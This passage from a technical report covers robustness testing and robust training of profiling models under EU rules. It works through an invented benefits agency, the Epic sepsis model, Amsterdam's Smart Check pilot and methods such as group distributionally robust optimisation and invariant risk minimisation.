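| Council of Europe, CM/Rec(2021)8, paragraphs 3.10, 3.11, 7.7 and 7.8 | Limit errors, re-evaluate inferences, keep the system reliable, meet accuracy thresholds, ensure robustness to new data | Governments, which should promote the principles among controllers | None on controllers | Adopted 3 November 2021 |
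| Convention 108+ | Accurate and up-to-date personal data, among other principles | States that ratify it | Binding once in force; 34 of 38 ratifications in May 2026 | Open for signature since 10 October 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Accurate personal data; its reach over predictions is disputed | Controllers | Binding | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits and safeguards for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Controllers, including some producers of scores after SCHUFA | Binding | Applies since 25 May 2018; SCHUFA judgment 7 December 2023 |
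| GDPR, Recital 71 | Appropriate statistical procedures and minimal risk of error | Controllers | Guides interpretation | Same date as the GDPR |
| WP251 guidelines | Attention to accuracy at every stage of profiling | Controllers | Guidance | Revised 6 February 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 15(1) and 15(4) | Appropriate and consistent robustness; resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Providers of high-risk systems, including all Annex III systems that profile people | Binding from the dates of application | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
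| AI Act, Recital 75 | Resilience to unexpected situations; safe interruption | Providers of high-risk systems | Guides interpretation | Same dates as Article 15 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity, with no robustness requirement | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

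## Specifying and testing robustness before release

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's recommendation leave it to the organisation responsible for a model to decide how to measure robustness, what range of changes in the input data to cover, and how much loss of performance to tolerate. Before release, the organisation lists the changes it can foresee and decides how much loss it will accept. It then tests the model on past cases chosen to resemble those changes, runs it on live cases without acting on its output, and decides whether to release it.

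### Listing the foreseeable changes

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the use case, the data and the type of model determine which changes matter. For the invented benefits agency, new legislation and a changing job market matter because of the use case, and redesigned forms and merged offices matter because of the data. The type of model can add further risks. For example, a model built from decision trees treats all incomes above the highest in its training data alike, so several years of inflation could push many applicants into a range where it no longer distinguishes between their incomes.

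Most of the knowledge about which changes to expect is not in the data. Caseworkers know which fields applicants misunderstand, and the legal department knows which rules are about to change. The agency can then match each expected change with a test.

| Change the invented agency expects | Test before release | Assumption behind the test |
|---|---|---|
| More self-employed applicants | Give past self-employed cases more weight | The error within each group stays the same |
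| New rule on business expenses | Caseworkers judge old applications again under the new rule | Applicants fill in the form as before |
| Merger of district offices | Leave out one office at a time and test on it | The merged office resembles the existing ones |
| Redesigned form | Remove or combine the same fields in old records | People would have given the same answers |
| Gradual change from year to year | Train on earlier years and test on the latest | Next year differs from this year about as much as this year did from the last |

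### Choosing the measure, the groups and the tolerance

Precision and recall are common measures that separate false flags from missed mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged applications that contain a mistake, and recall is the share of all mistakes that the model flags. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a shop that may prioritize recall, accepting false alarms to catch most shoplifters. A benefits agency has more reason to care about precision, because each false alarm puts an innocent applicant through an investigation. The agency could combine the two errors into one figure by giving one kind more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that choosing a weight requires assuming that the two harms are comparable.

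Precision also depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose a model flags 70% of applications with a mistake and 30% of those without. If half of all applications contain a mistake, 70% of its flags are right. If only 7% do, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.07\times 0.70}{0.07\times 0.70+0.93\times 0.30}\approx 15\%.$$

The model would pass a test that required its two error rates to stay stable, but it would fail badly on precision. An agency that wants to limit needless investigations should define its tolerance in terms of precision, at the base rate it expects in use.

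The agency also needs a limit for each group that might fare worse. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of groups, such as men and women or age groups, the same in the test set as in the full data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that doing this for several properties at once requires a very large data set. Developers with less data often preserve the proportions for each property separately but distort those for combinations of properties, so a high error rate in a group such as older women born abroad can go unnoticed.

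Small groups also make the results uncertain. If a model is wrong on a share $\hat e$ of $n$ randomly drawn cases, an approximate 95% interval for its true error rate is

$$\hat e\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}}.$$

A random test set of 2,000 of the invented agency's past cases contains about 200 self-employed applicants. If the error rate for them is 20%, the interval is 14.5% to 25.5%, or 5.5 percentage points either way. If the agency has set a limit of 25% for this group, the test cannot confirm that the model meets it. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,540 self-employed cases. Detecting a change in the error rate is harder, because both figures are uncertain. The difference between two samples of 200 has a margin of about 7.8 points, so a real rise from 20% to 25% would usually be indistinguishable from chance. The agency will probably have to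 check more self-employed applicants specifically for the test.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting models that rely on shortcut features. In all but one of its data sets, the minority groups had only two examples each. With so few examples, the usual practice of trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best on held-out cases worked poorly. The scores overestimated the final test results, and on the more complex data sets, choosing by score sometimes led to the wrong settings. Chance alone can produce such errors. A rule that guesses at random gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so among 20 such rules, if their guesses are independent, the probability that at least one gets both right is over 99%. For the same reason, cases that developers have used to choose between models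 cannot also serve as the final test.

### Building tests from past cases

The simplest way to imitate deployment is to test the model on data from a later period than its training data. The hypothetical agency could train on applications up to the end of one year and test on those from the next. A random split would train and test the model on cases from the same months. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses TabReD, a benchmark whose developers argue that all tabular data are tied to a time and that tests should split them by time. Such a test measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two periods, but it can't measure the effect of a law that has not yet come into force. Investigators also finish the easy cases first, so results from the latest cases can be misleading, and the agency should wait until nearly all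 outcomes are known.

To test how the model would perform in a new region or site, the agency trains it on all offices but one, tests it on the office left out, and repeats this for each office. The number of offices limits what the agency can learn. With five offices, it has five observations of how much offices differ, however many applicants each one serves.

Models that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ greatly on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained models to find tumour tissue in images from several hospitals. Among the models that reached 95% accuracy at those hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital, where samples were stained and scanned differently, ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. Measuring accuracy only at the original hospitals would not have revealed which models would work at the new one.

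The agency can also withhold a particular kind of case. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 traffic scenes used to train models that predict where vehicles will go. It ranks the scenes by a chosen characteristic and keeps the top 15% for testing. With a random split, the average error in the predicted end position was 0.4% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. When the researchers tested the models on the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, and masked those road users from view, the error was about 20% higher. Yet the rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, perhaps because masking left fewer road users to collide with. Someone who looked only at collisions would have concluded that the models had improved. The invented agency might similarly withhold the 15% of applicants with the most sources of income.

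Part of the extra error in such a test may arise because the withheld cases are difficult for any model. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Liu and colleagues compare the old model $h_P$ with the best model $h$ that one could train on the new distribution:

$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\varepsilon_Q(h_P)}{\min_h \varepsilon_Q(h)}-1.$$

If the old model is wrong on 17% of cases and a model trained on new data would be wrong on 12%, the relative regret is about 0.42. If the new model would also be wrong on 17%, the regret is zero and retraining will not help. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group by sex and race in several standard data sets, including census records and the COMPAS criminal justice records, and tested them on the smallest. The regret was small, so good results on those data sets are weak evidence that a model can cope with a changed relation between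 inputs and outcomes.

An agency can choose some test splits automatically. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* uses statistical properties of the data, such as how much information the inputs carry about the outcome, to select the test cases. Its splits produced larger differences than random ones and were often more realistic. Results on some splits still failed to predict how models performed on real new data, and in those cases artificial data designed to match the expected population worked better.

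Simulation lets the agency test one change at a time. To test a rise in the self-employed share from 10% to 40%, it gives the past self-employed cases more weight and obtains the expected error of 11%. The margin of error grows from about 1.1 points to 2.3 because the result now depends much more on the same 200 people. The simulation also assumes that newly self-employed applicants resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true of people who have just lost a job.

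Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, simulate a change in the link between the source of a record and the outcome. Their example is a clinic that supplies notes on patients selected for suspected drug abuse and later switches to sending notes on all its patients. A model that has learned to recognise the clinic's style will then overestimate drug abuse there. They measure the strength of the link as

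$$\log\alpha=\log\frac{P(y=1\mid \text{source }1)}{P(y=1\mid \text{source }0)},$$

which is zero when the outcome is equally common in both sources. Suppose that in the invented agency the district office that ran the campaign against errors found mistakes in 28 of 100 files, while the other offices found them in 10%. Here $\alpha$ is 2.8. By keeping all 72 correct files and only 8 of the faulty ones, the agency lowers the office's rate to 10% and $\alpha$ to 1. If the error rises sharply on this test set, the model probably relies on the office code or on something that stands in for it. The agency can repeat the test with $\alpha$ below 1 to see how quickly performance worsens. These tests give no indication of how likely the change is.

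### Finding the cause of a loss

A test that shows a loss of accuracy does not show how to fix it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating the loss due to changes in the inputs from the loss due to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The method requires enough new cases with known outcomes to evaluate the model, but not necessarily enough to train another.

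The difficulty is that one can compare the old and new relations only for kinds of people who appear in both data sets. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, which gives most weight to people common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate on old cases with input $x$ and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate on new ones. The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$\varepsilon_Q-\varepsilon_P=\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, old to shared}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to new}}.$$

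In practice, an analyst takes the following steps:

1. Pool the old and new cases and train a classifier to tell them apart from the inputs alone. For each case, it gives a probability $\pi(x)$ that the case is new.
2. With equal numbers of old and new cases, weight each old case by $\pi(x)$ and each new case by $1-\pi(x)$. Cases that the classifier cannot place with confidence then count the most. (Unequal numbers require a correction to the weights.)
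3. Calculate the model's error on the old cases and on the new cases, with and without the weights, and take the differences between the four results.

At the invented agency, both the mix of applicants and the expenses rule have now changed. Since 10% of old applicants and 40% of new ones are self-employed, $\pi$ is 0.8 for a self-employed applicant and 0.4 for an employee. The shared distribution is about 82% employees and 18% self-employed. The error rates are 6.5% on old cases, 7.7% on weighted old cases, 10.5% on weighted new cases and 17% on new cases. The changed relation accounts for 2.7 points of the 10.5-point rise in error, and the two input terms account for 1.2 and 6.5 points (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding).

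The 2.7 points understate the effect of the new rule, because the last term measures the effect of having more self-employed applicants under that rule. Under the old rule, that term would have been only 3.3 points. Cai and colleagues call the boundary between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary, but they found that using other definitions of the shared distribution changed their conclusions little. The division is also less reliable when old and new cases barely overlap, because the comparison then depends on a few people.

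Even so, the split helps the agency choose a remedy. When the loss comes mainly from a larger share of difficult but familiar cases, the developers can retrain the model on reweighted old data. When it comes from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the old data, someone has to collect cases from those groups. When the changed relation causes a large loss, the developers need new outcome data or a variable that the old data lacked.

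Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis:

| What they changed | Main source of loss | Remedy | Accuracy on the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | Relation | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | Inputs rarely seen in training | Collect cases of all ages | 66% to 73% |
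| Trained with too many people aged 25 or under | Inputs familiar from training | Reweight the old cases | 69% to 80% |

Someone who knew only that the model did worse on the general population could not tell the two age experiments apart, but the developers had to pay for new data in the first and could reuse their existing data in the second.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a shift they had not created, using the income model that lost 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico. They found that the relation between the model's inputs and income changed most among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Because these jobs depend on communication, the researchers added a census variable for English proficiency, which reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a variable that repairs a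 model in one place may not help in another.

They also simulated collecting 250 cases with known outcomes from Puerto Rico. Choosing the cases from the affected group improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. They describe the result as preliminary and warn that targeted collection may raise privacy concerns for marginalised groups.

### The WhyShift study of data in tables

The Puerto Rico case comes from WhyShift, a collection of tests that Liu and colleagues built from five data sets. Three come from a large US census survey and record whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars, have moved house in the past year or have public health insurance. The fourth records the severity of road accidents, and the fifth records the length of taxi rides. The researchers trained 22 types of model, each with 200 settings, and applied the method of Cai and colleagues to the best version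 of XGBoost, a widely used type.

| Outcome | From | To | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from changed relation | $R^2$, old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| High income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
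| Severe accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the natural moves between places, the changed relation accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the 169 pairs of populations with a large loss. This is weaker evidence than 169 independent comparisons would be, because the pairs come from only seven settings. Each setting compares one starting population with many others, so an unusual starting population affects every comparison in that setting. The later version by Wang and colleagues, which covers 45 methods, is not independent confirmation, because its data overlap with the original's.

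The study gives an agency good reason to check whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed when it moves a model to a new place. Neither the study nor *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, whose 15 tasks include some from finance and public policy, can replace the agency's own tests. The software that Liu and colleagues published is more directly useful because other researchers can run the split on their own data, as *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) did.

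### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

All this testing would matter less if the model that did best on old data also did best on new data. Miller and colleagues found that this often holds for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line:

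$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on old data}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For several pairs of data sets, $R^2$ was above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Changing the size of a model, the amount of training data or the length of training moved it along the line but not away from it. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

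Where models' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their accuracy on the ordinary test set, developers can pick the model with the best test score. They still cannot tell from that score how accurate the model will be in use, because accuracy on new data is usually lower, by an amount that depends on the data.

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions, among them the tumour images and some kinds of artificial noise. In WhyShift, the pattern was weak wherever the changed relation caused most of the loss (last column of the table), and Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness to that change. Their explanation fits the two settings where the relation changed little, which have the highest $R^2$, but not the order of the others. The changed relation accounts for the largest share of the loss in the taxi data, yet their $R^2$ is higher than that of the accident data, where the share is only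 60%. An agency moving a model to a new region should therefore not choose between models on the ordinary test score alone.

Wrong labels can even reverse the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. In the old data, the digits were coloured so that the colour weakly predicted the digit, and some images had the wrong label. The new data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. Models that did better on the old data also did better on the new data when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The paper reports the same reversal in satellite images, and it disappeared when training stopped before the models fitted the wrong labels exactly. This matters for profiling because the outcomes in the training data are often the judgments of busy caseworkers, who sometimes make mistakes.

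### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

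Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63, a result that Cai and colleagues cite as "substantially worse" than the vendor's claims. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the results were as follows:

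| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find each true case. The researchers also checked whether the alerts added to what doctors already knew, and found that the model identified 183 patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

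The study included more than 2,500 cases of sepsis, so chance cannot explain the gap between its results and the vendor's figures. The gap could be due to differences in the patients, in clinical practice or in the definition of sepsis. A different definition changes which alerts count as correct, even if the patients are identical. The study shows that a hospital cannot rely on a vendor's figures without testing the model on its own patients, but it does not show which remedy would have worked.

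*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with those in the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker, and COVID-19 produces many of the same signs as sepsis. The study did not check which alerts were correct, so it cannot show how much accuracy changed, but it does show how much the workload can change within weeks. A hospital could have simulated part of this in 2019 by removing patients admitted for planned operations from its test data, but it had no COVID-19 records with which to simulate the effect of the disease itself.

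### Running the model on live applications without acting on its output

The agency knows the outcomes of past cases only for people it decided to check, and no way of splitting those cases fixes this. A silent run partly solves the problem. The model scores every new application and the agency stores the scores, but caseworkers decide as usual without seeing them. The model's errors do no harm during the run because nobody acts on the scores.

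Staff will notice some problems within days, before any outcome is known, such as the model flagging 33% of live applications when the agency can investigate only 10%, or a redesigned form leaving a field empty. Measuring errors takes longer, because the agency must fully check a random sample of applications as well as those its caseworkers find suspicious. Suppose it checks 500 at random and 7% contain a mistake. The 465 correct applications are enough to estimate a false-flag rate of 30% to within about 4 points, but with only 35 faulty ones, an estimated recall of 70% has a margin of about 15 points. Checking more high-scoring applications would find more faulty ones, as long as the agency corrects for the unequal chances of selection in its estimates.

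Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, which Lighthouse Reports described in 2025, shows why testing on live applications matters. Suppose, as in the illustration above, that a model flags 70% of the applications it should and 30% of those it shouldn't. The base rate fell from about half of the training cases to about 7% of ordinary applications, and that change alone would cut the share of correct flags from about 70% to 15%. The city's own rates may have differed, but a model that looked useful in development could, in this way, lead mainly to more investigations in the pilot.

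How the training cases were selected may also explain why the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often in the pilot. Even the people in the training data whose applications proved sound had looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate. They may differ from ordinary applicants, and by more in some groups than in others.

Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of simple valid applications and 50% of complicated ones. If half of the valid applications in the training data are complicated, for both Dutch nationals and other applicants, the model wrongly flags 30% of each group's valid applications and looks fair. If 30% of Dutch nationals' valid applications are complicated in ordinary use but only 10% of other applicants' are, the same model wrongly flags 22% of Dutch nationals' valid applications and 14% of other applicants'.

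The difference could also be due to chance, because a short pilot leaves few cases in each group. With 700 sound applications from one group, 300 from the other and a wrong-flag rate of 20%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points. A city therefore needs to calculate before the pilot begins how large a difference it can detect.

A silent run also has limits. Three months in summer will not include people who apply after seasonal work ends in autumn. Because the scores stay hidden, the run also cannot show how people react to them. Caseworkers may trust a flag too much or ignore it, and applicants may change what they write once they learn what triggers one. The next step is therefore a small pilot in which staff see the flags, with a fixed end date and a way to correct mistakes. Amsterdam ran a pilot of this kind and stopped the project before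 a full release.

### Deciding on release

The invented agency now compares the results with the limits it set at the start. It should compare the unfavourable end of each interval with the limit, not just the estimate, because otherwise a smaller test is easier to pass. Suppose the agency requires an overall error of at most 11.5%. In the test with 40% self-employed applicants, the model's error is 11%, which is within the limit, but the interval extends to 13.3%. The agency needs more self-employed cases before it can rely on that result. When caseworkers reassess old applications under the new expenses rule, the model's error is 17%, so it clearly fails.

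Because a weak model can also be stable, Navarro and colleagues compare each model with a very simple one. For a public agency, the natural comparison is the process the model would replace. Smart Check performed barely better than Amsterdam's manual process, which would have been a reason to stop even if the model had performed as well as it did in development.

A failed test does not always rule out release. The invented agency's model misjudges 5% of employees under both the old rule and the new one. The agency could release it for employees only and leave self-employed applicants to caseworkers, provided the software can reliably tell the two groups apart. It could also wait until enough people have applied under the new rule to retrain the model. If it releases the model for everyone because the overall error on last year's applicants looked acceptable, it will know that more than a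 third of the model's decisions on the self-employed may be wrong.

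## Training for changes not known in advance

If tests show that a model loses too much accuracy under foreseeable changes, its developers can try to train a more robust one. But they rarely know how large the changes will be. The invented benefits agency, for example, expects more self-employed applicants but doesn't know whether their share will reach 20% or 40%.

Ordinary training offers no protection against this uncertainty. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on past cases,

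$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a poor prediction. Each case counts equally, so a small group has little influence on the result. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that a model trained this way also exploits every correlation in the pooled data, including shortcuts that later disappear.

### Two models and an uncertain mix of applicants

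Suppose the agency has two models. Model A comes from ordinary training and misjudges 5% of employees and 20% of self-employed applicants. Model B comes from a method that gives the self-employed more weight, and it misjudges 8% and 12%. If a share $s$ of applicants is self-employed, the overall errors in percent are

$$\varepsilon_A=5+15s,\qquad \varepsilon_B=8+4s.$$

The two are equal when $s=3/11$, or about 27%.

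| Self-employed share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| 27% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 11% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 12% |

With 10,000 applications and the old mix, choosing B instead of A means 270 more mistakes on employees and 80 fewer on the self-employed. If the self-employed share is 40%, it means 180 more and 320 fewer. Because the error rates of A and B both rise linearly with $s$, the expected error of each depends only on the average share the agency expects. If the agency thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 25%, and A is slightly better (8.75% error against 9%). The agency could still reasonably choose B, either to avoid A's 11% error at a 40% share or because it considers a 20% error rate unacceptable for any group.

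The agency could also use A for employees and B for everyone else, because the application form records whether someone is self-employed. The overall error is then 5.7% with the old mix and 7.8% with the new one, in both cases lower than with either model alone. A single model that does well in every group is therefore most valuable when developers know the groups during training but the system cannot use them to decide cases. New applications may not record the group, or the law may forbid using it, as it may for ethnic origin.

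### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the standard way to obtain a model like B. It replaces the overall average with the largest of the group averages:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. During training, the software calculates each group's loss, increases the weight of the groups with high losses, adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats.

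A model that does well on this measure is protected against any change in the mix. The loss for a mix of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Model B's overall error will stay at or below 12% as long as the cases within each group stay the same. The new rule on business expenses would break that condition, and B's error could then rise as far as A's.

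Developers need a group label for every training case and enough cases in each group. They also have to stop a large neural network from fitting the training cases too closely. If it fits them almost perfectly, every group's training loss is near zero and training can barely reduce the largest one further, even if the network does badly on new self-employed applicants. Another weakness appears when one group is hard for any model. If every model misjudges at least 12% of the self-employed, a model that misjudges 11% of employees scores as well as one that misjudges 8%.

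In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tried this objective on five tabular data sets, including records of income and credit card default. They started from a pretrained model for tables and adjusted only 0.016% of its parameters. They assumed the groups were unlabelled, so they estimated the groups by clustering similar cases. Average accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%.

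Average accuracy across groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%, but accuracy on the old mix could still have fallen, because Kim and colleagues gave each group equal weight in that average. By the same calculation, model A would score 87.5% and model B 90%, although A makes fewer mistakes with the old mix. Each group was also defined by the outcome together with a personal or other attribute. A model that predicts a rare outcome more often will do better in the groups where that outcome occurs, so part of the gain may have come with more false alarms. On the credit card data, accuracy in the worst group rose from 31% to 60%.

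The gains were smaller on census income data from three US states, where average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. An agency that adopts the method still has to check accuracy for each group afterwards.

### Protecting against every nearby distribution

When nobody knows which groups matter, developers can instead prepare for every distribution within some distance $r$ of the training data:

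$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat P)\le r}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training cases, and the set of distributions within $r$ of it is called a ball. This approach needs no group labels, but someone has to choose the distance measure $d$ and the radius $r$. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) explains that a small ball may exclude the distribution the model will be used on, while a large one can make the model too cautious.

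The invented agency can see this by considering only changes in the mix. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts a self-employed share $s$ at a distance of

$$d(s)=s\ln\frac{s}{0.1}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.9}$$

from the original 10%. A share of 40% lies at a distance of 0.31, and the 27% share at which the models tie lies at about 0.12. With a radius below 0.12, the worst mix in the ball still favours A. With a larger radius, it favours B. The agency cannot work out from its past cases which radius is right.

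Because a ball usually allows changes in any part of the data, training may also concentrate on cases that caseworkers labeled wrongly. Cetinkaya and colleagues show that when outcomes may change in frequency under a penalty based on this divergence, the worst distribution multiplies each outcome's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. The same formula applies to individual cases, and a case with a wrong label often has a high loss.

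Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived bounds that show what the radius buys. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another. If the new distribution lies at distance $D$ from the old one, the excess loss on new cases is at most

$$L\,D+c \;\;\text{(ordinary)},\qquad L\max(0,D-r)+C(r)+c' \;\;\text{(robust)}.$$

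$L$ limits how sharply the loss can change with the data. $C(r)$ is the penalty for caution, which grows with the radius $r$, and $c$ and $c'$ cover terms that do not depend on $r$. Increasing $r$ towards $D$ removes the effect of the shift from the bound but raises $C(r)$. These are upper limits, so a smaller one for the robust model does not prove that it will be more accurate.

No method is reliable under arbitrary unknown shifts, so Li and colleagues compare methods for cases where developers know something about the shift. Training for the worst case within a ball of distributions works better when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction. When they know the direction but have greatly underestimated the size, robust satisficing can do better. In this method, developers set an acceptable loss and minimise how quickly the loss rises above that level as the data distribution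 shifts. Simulations of stock ordering supported this comparison, but an agency would still have to express its knowledge of the shift as a distance.

Evidence from real data is promising but mostly comes from researchers testing their own methods. Cetinkaya and colleagues report that their way of combining models by robust satisficing beat established methods under several shifts in text data. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) compared several ball-based and related methods on 14 tabular data sets, with 15 runs on each, and its own method did best on most data sets.

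### Keeping only the relations that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation aims to remove shortcuts. Developers divide the training data into environments, such as years or hospitals, in which the shortcut works to different degrees. They then look for features from which the same prediction rule is the best one in every environment. If $\Phi$ turns a record into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction and $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

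$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every } e.$$

In the invented agency, one office sent its worst files for checking during a campaign. The best rule gives the office code a lot of weight in the campaign year and none in other years. No single rule that uses the code is best in every year, so $\Phi$ has to leave it out. An exact search is usually too hard, so the software adds a penalty whenever a small change to $w$ would reduce the loss in one of the environments.

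The method needs labelled data from several environments, and the shortcut has to vary between them. If the campaign ran throughout the years in the training data, the office code would seem to have a stable relation to the outcome and pass the test. The data must also contain enough stable features to predict the outcome without the shortcut.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much a model could gain by ignoring an unreliable feature. An object's shape determined its class, while its colour matched the class in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. A model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. But the researchers chose the feature for this predictor, whereas invariant risk minimisation has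 to identify it during training.

The gain was much smaller when the method had to find the stable feature itself. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports tests on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. With 500 training images, accuracy on the shifted test data was 72% for invariant risk minimisation and 69% for ordinary training, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91% and 90%. Quadrupling the data improved ordinary training by 21 points, compared with the 3 points gained by using invariant risk minimisation with 500 images. Removing the colour gave 82% accuracy with 500 images and 93% with 2,000. An agency that has identified a shortcut in one field would usually do better to delete that field than to use invariant risk minimisation.

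### Altering the training cases or refitting the last layer

Data augmentation keeps the ordinary objective but applies it to altered copies of the training cases:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x_i)),y_i)\big],$$

where $T$ is a set of alterations that the developers choose. They might crop, rotate or recolour photographs, because a cow remains a cow. They need no group labels or environments, but they must know that the alterations leave the outcome unchanged and resemble changes the model will meet. Tables allow fewer safe alterations. The invented agency can blank out optional fields or merge two income fields to prepare for a new form. It cannot safely alter the reported income itself, because a correct form might then contain a mistake.

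Refitting the last layer works only for neural networks. The earlier layers of a network calculate features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. In a method called deep feature reweighting, developers first train the whole network in the ordinary way. They then freeze everything except the last layer, assemble a small data set $B$ with equal numbers from each group, and refit the last layer on it:

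$$\min_w\;\frac1{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(w\cdot\phi(x),y\big).$$

This method works if ordinary training has already produced the right features and has only given them the wrong weights. For instance, a classifier that uses grass to recognise cows may also have learned the shape of a cow. The method is quick, and developers need group labels for only a small part of the data. It cannot restore information that the earlier layers discarded.

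| Method | Conditions for it to work | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | New cases resemble past ones | Cases with outcomes |
| Group robust optimisation | The mix of groups changes, but the groups themselves do not | Group labels and enough cases per group |
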